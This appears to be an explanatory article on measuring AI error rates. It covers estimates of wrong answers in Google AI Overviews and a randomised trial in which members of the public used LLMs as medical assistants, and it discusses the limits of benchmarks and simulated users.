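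For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used software to enter 55,393 trending queries from a location in the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of them. The next table shows how the hourly total depends on the assumptions. The 1% error rate in its last row is invented.

| Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers per hour |
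|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 1% | 0.8 million |

The 13.7% isn't a reliable figure for all searches. Half of the trending queries were about sport, where overviews were rarer than average, and the share of queries with overviews ranged from 3.5% in beauty and fashion to 46.1% in hobbies and leisure. Each query also counted equally, regardless of how many people typed it.

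The error rate is even less certain. Google's spokesperson objected that the benchmark contained incorrect answers and said of the study, "It doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google." Oumi replied that Google prefers a fact-checked subset with about a quarter of the questions, and that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by at most about 3 percentage points. This largely answers the objection about incorrect answers, although 3 points is a third of a 9% error rate. The objection about real searches remains unanswered because the subset has the same kind of question.

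The results from Xu and colleagues support Google on that point. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the others. The other queries were so much more common that they still accounted for 64% of all overviews. SimpleQA contains only questions, so even if it represented users' questions perfectly, it would cover only 36% of the overviews in this sample. With a 9% error rate on those, the overall rate would be 3.9% if the other overviews were wrong 1% of the time and 16% if they were wrong 20% of the time. Google's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the 9% figure, but it doesn't show that the true rate is lower.

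Some features of the test probably made it harder than ordinary use. Oumi describes the questions as challenging. When a search showed no overview, Oumi's software waited a minute and tried again, up to several times. Google says it shows overviews only where it has high confidence in their quality, so the retries may have collected some answers that most users would not see.

Sampling error is small by comparison. For 4,326 answers and a 9% error rate, the 95% interval extends less than 1 percentage point on either side.

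The press totals count only wrong answers to the question asked. Oumi also checked whether each overview's cited sources supported everything in it, and found that 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported. It found about 33% of individual claims unsupported, whereas Xu and colleagues, only a month or two later, found 11.0% of 98,020 claims unsupported. The two studies used different queries and grading models. Oumi also compared claims with the passages Google cited, while Xu and colleagues searched the full text of the cited pages. An unsupported claim may still be true, so neither figure is a rate of false statements.

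These distinctions can blur further when others repeat the results. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), an AI-generated incident database entry that doesn't represent an official OECD view, reports the benchmark result as incorrect or unsupported answers in about 9–15% of search results. The claim that Google shows millions of wrong answers a day is much more likely to be right than any particular total, since even the last row of the table would mean about 19 million a day.

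### Trials with members of the public

All these cases are counts of bad replies, but a good reply helps only if the user asks the right question and understands the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, one model per group, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine. Each group gave 600 responses.

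The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and ran a version in which a language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real users with a model's help | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Real users who used a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

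The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when tested alone, but in only 66–73% of the transcripts of their conversations with participants. One reason was that some participants left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. Even when the model suggested a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

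The failure rate on the same task depends on where one measures it. It was about 5% for the models alone, about 30% for their replies to participants, and over 65% for participants' final answers. A grader who read only the replies would miss the increase from about 30% to over 65%.

In one case, two people sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. A model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Each message got only one response, so it's unclear whether the small difference in wording or the random sampling changed the advice.

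Neither benchmark questions nor simulated users predicted real users' results well. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it had a success rate below 20%. The simulated users did better than real ones and varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the ten simulated users either all chose the right level of care or all chose wrongly. How well simulated users named conditions in a scenario did not predict how well real people did (the regression slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, where 1 would mean that differences between scenarios carried over fully). For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33.

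This is a reason for caution about conversational benchmarks that rely on simulated users. Replays of recorded conversations use real people's messages, but they can't show how those people would have reacted to the new reply.

The trial has its own limits. Participants imagined an illness, without the fear or pain that might change what they wrote, and the ten scenarios covered common conditions. The models date from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would do any better. They also added the tests without human participants after registering the study's design. The trial is large enough to reveal common problems, but a dangerous reply that occurs once in 10,000 responses would have only about a 6% chance of appearing in a group of 600.
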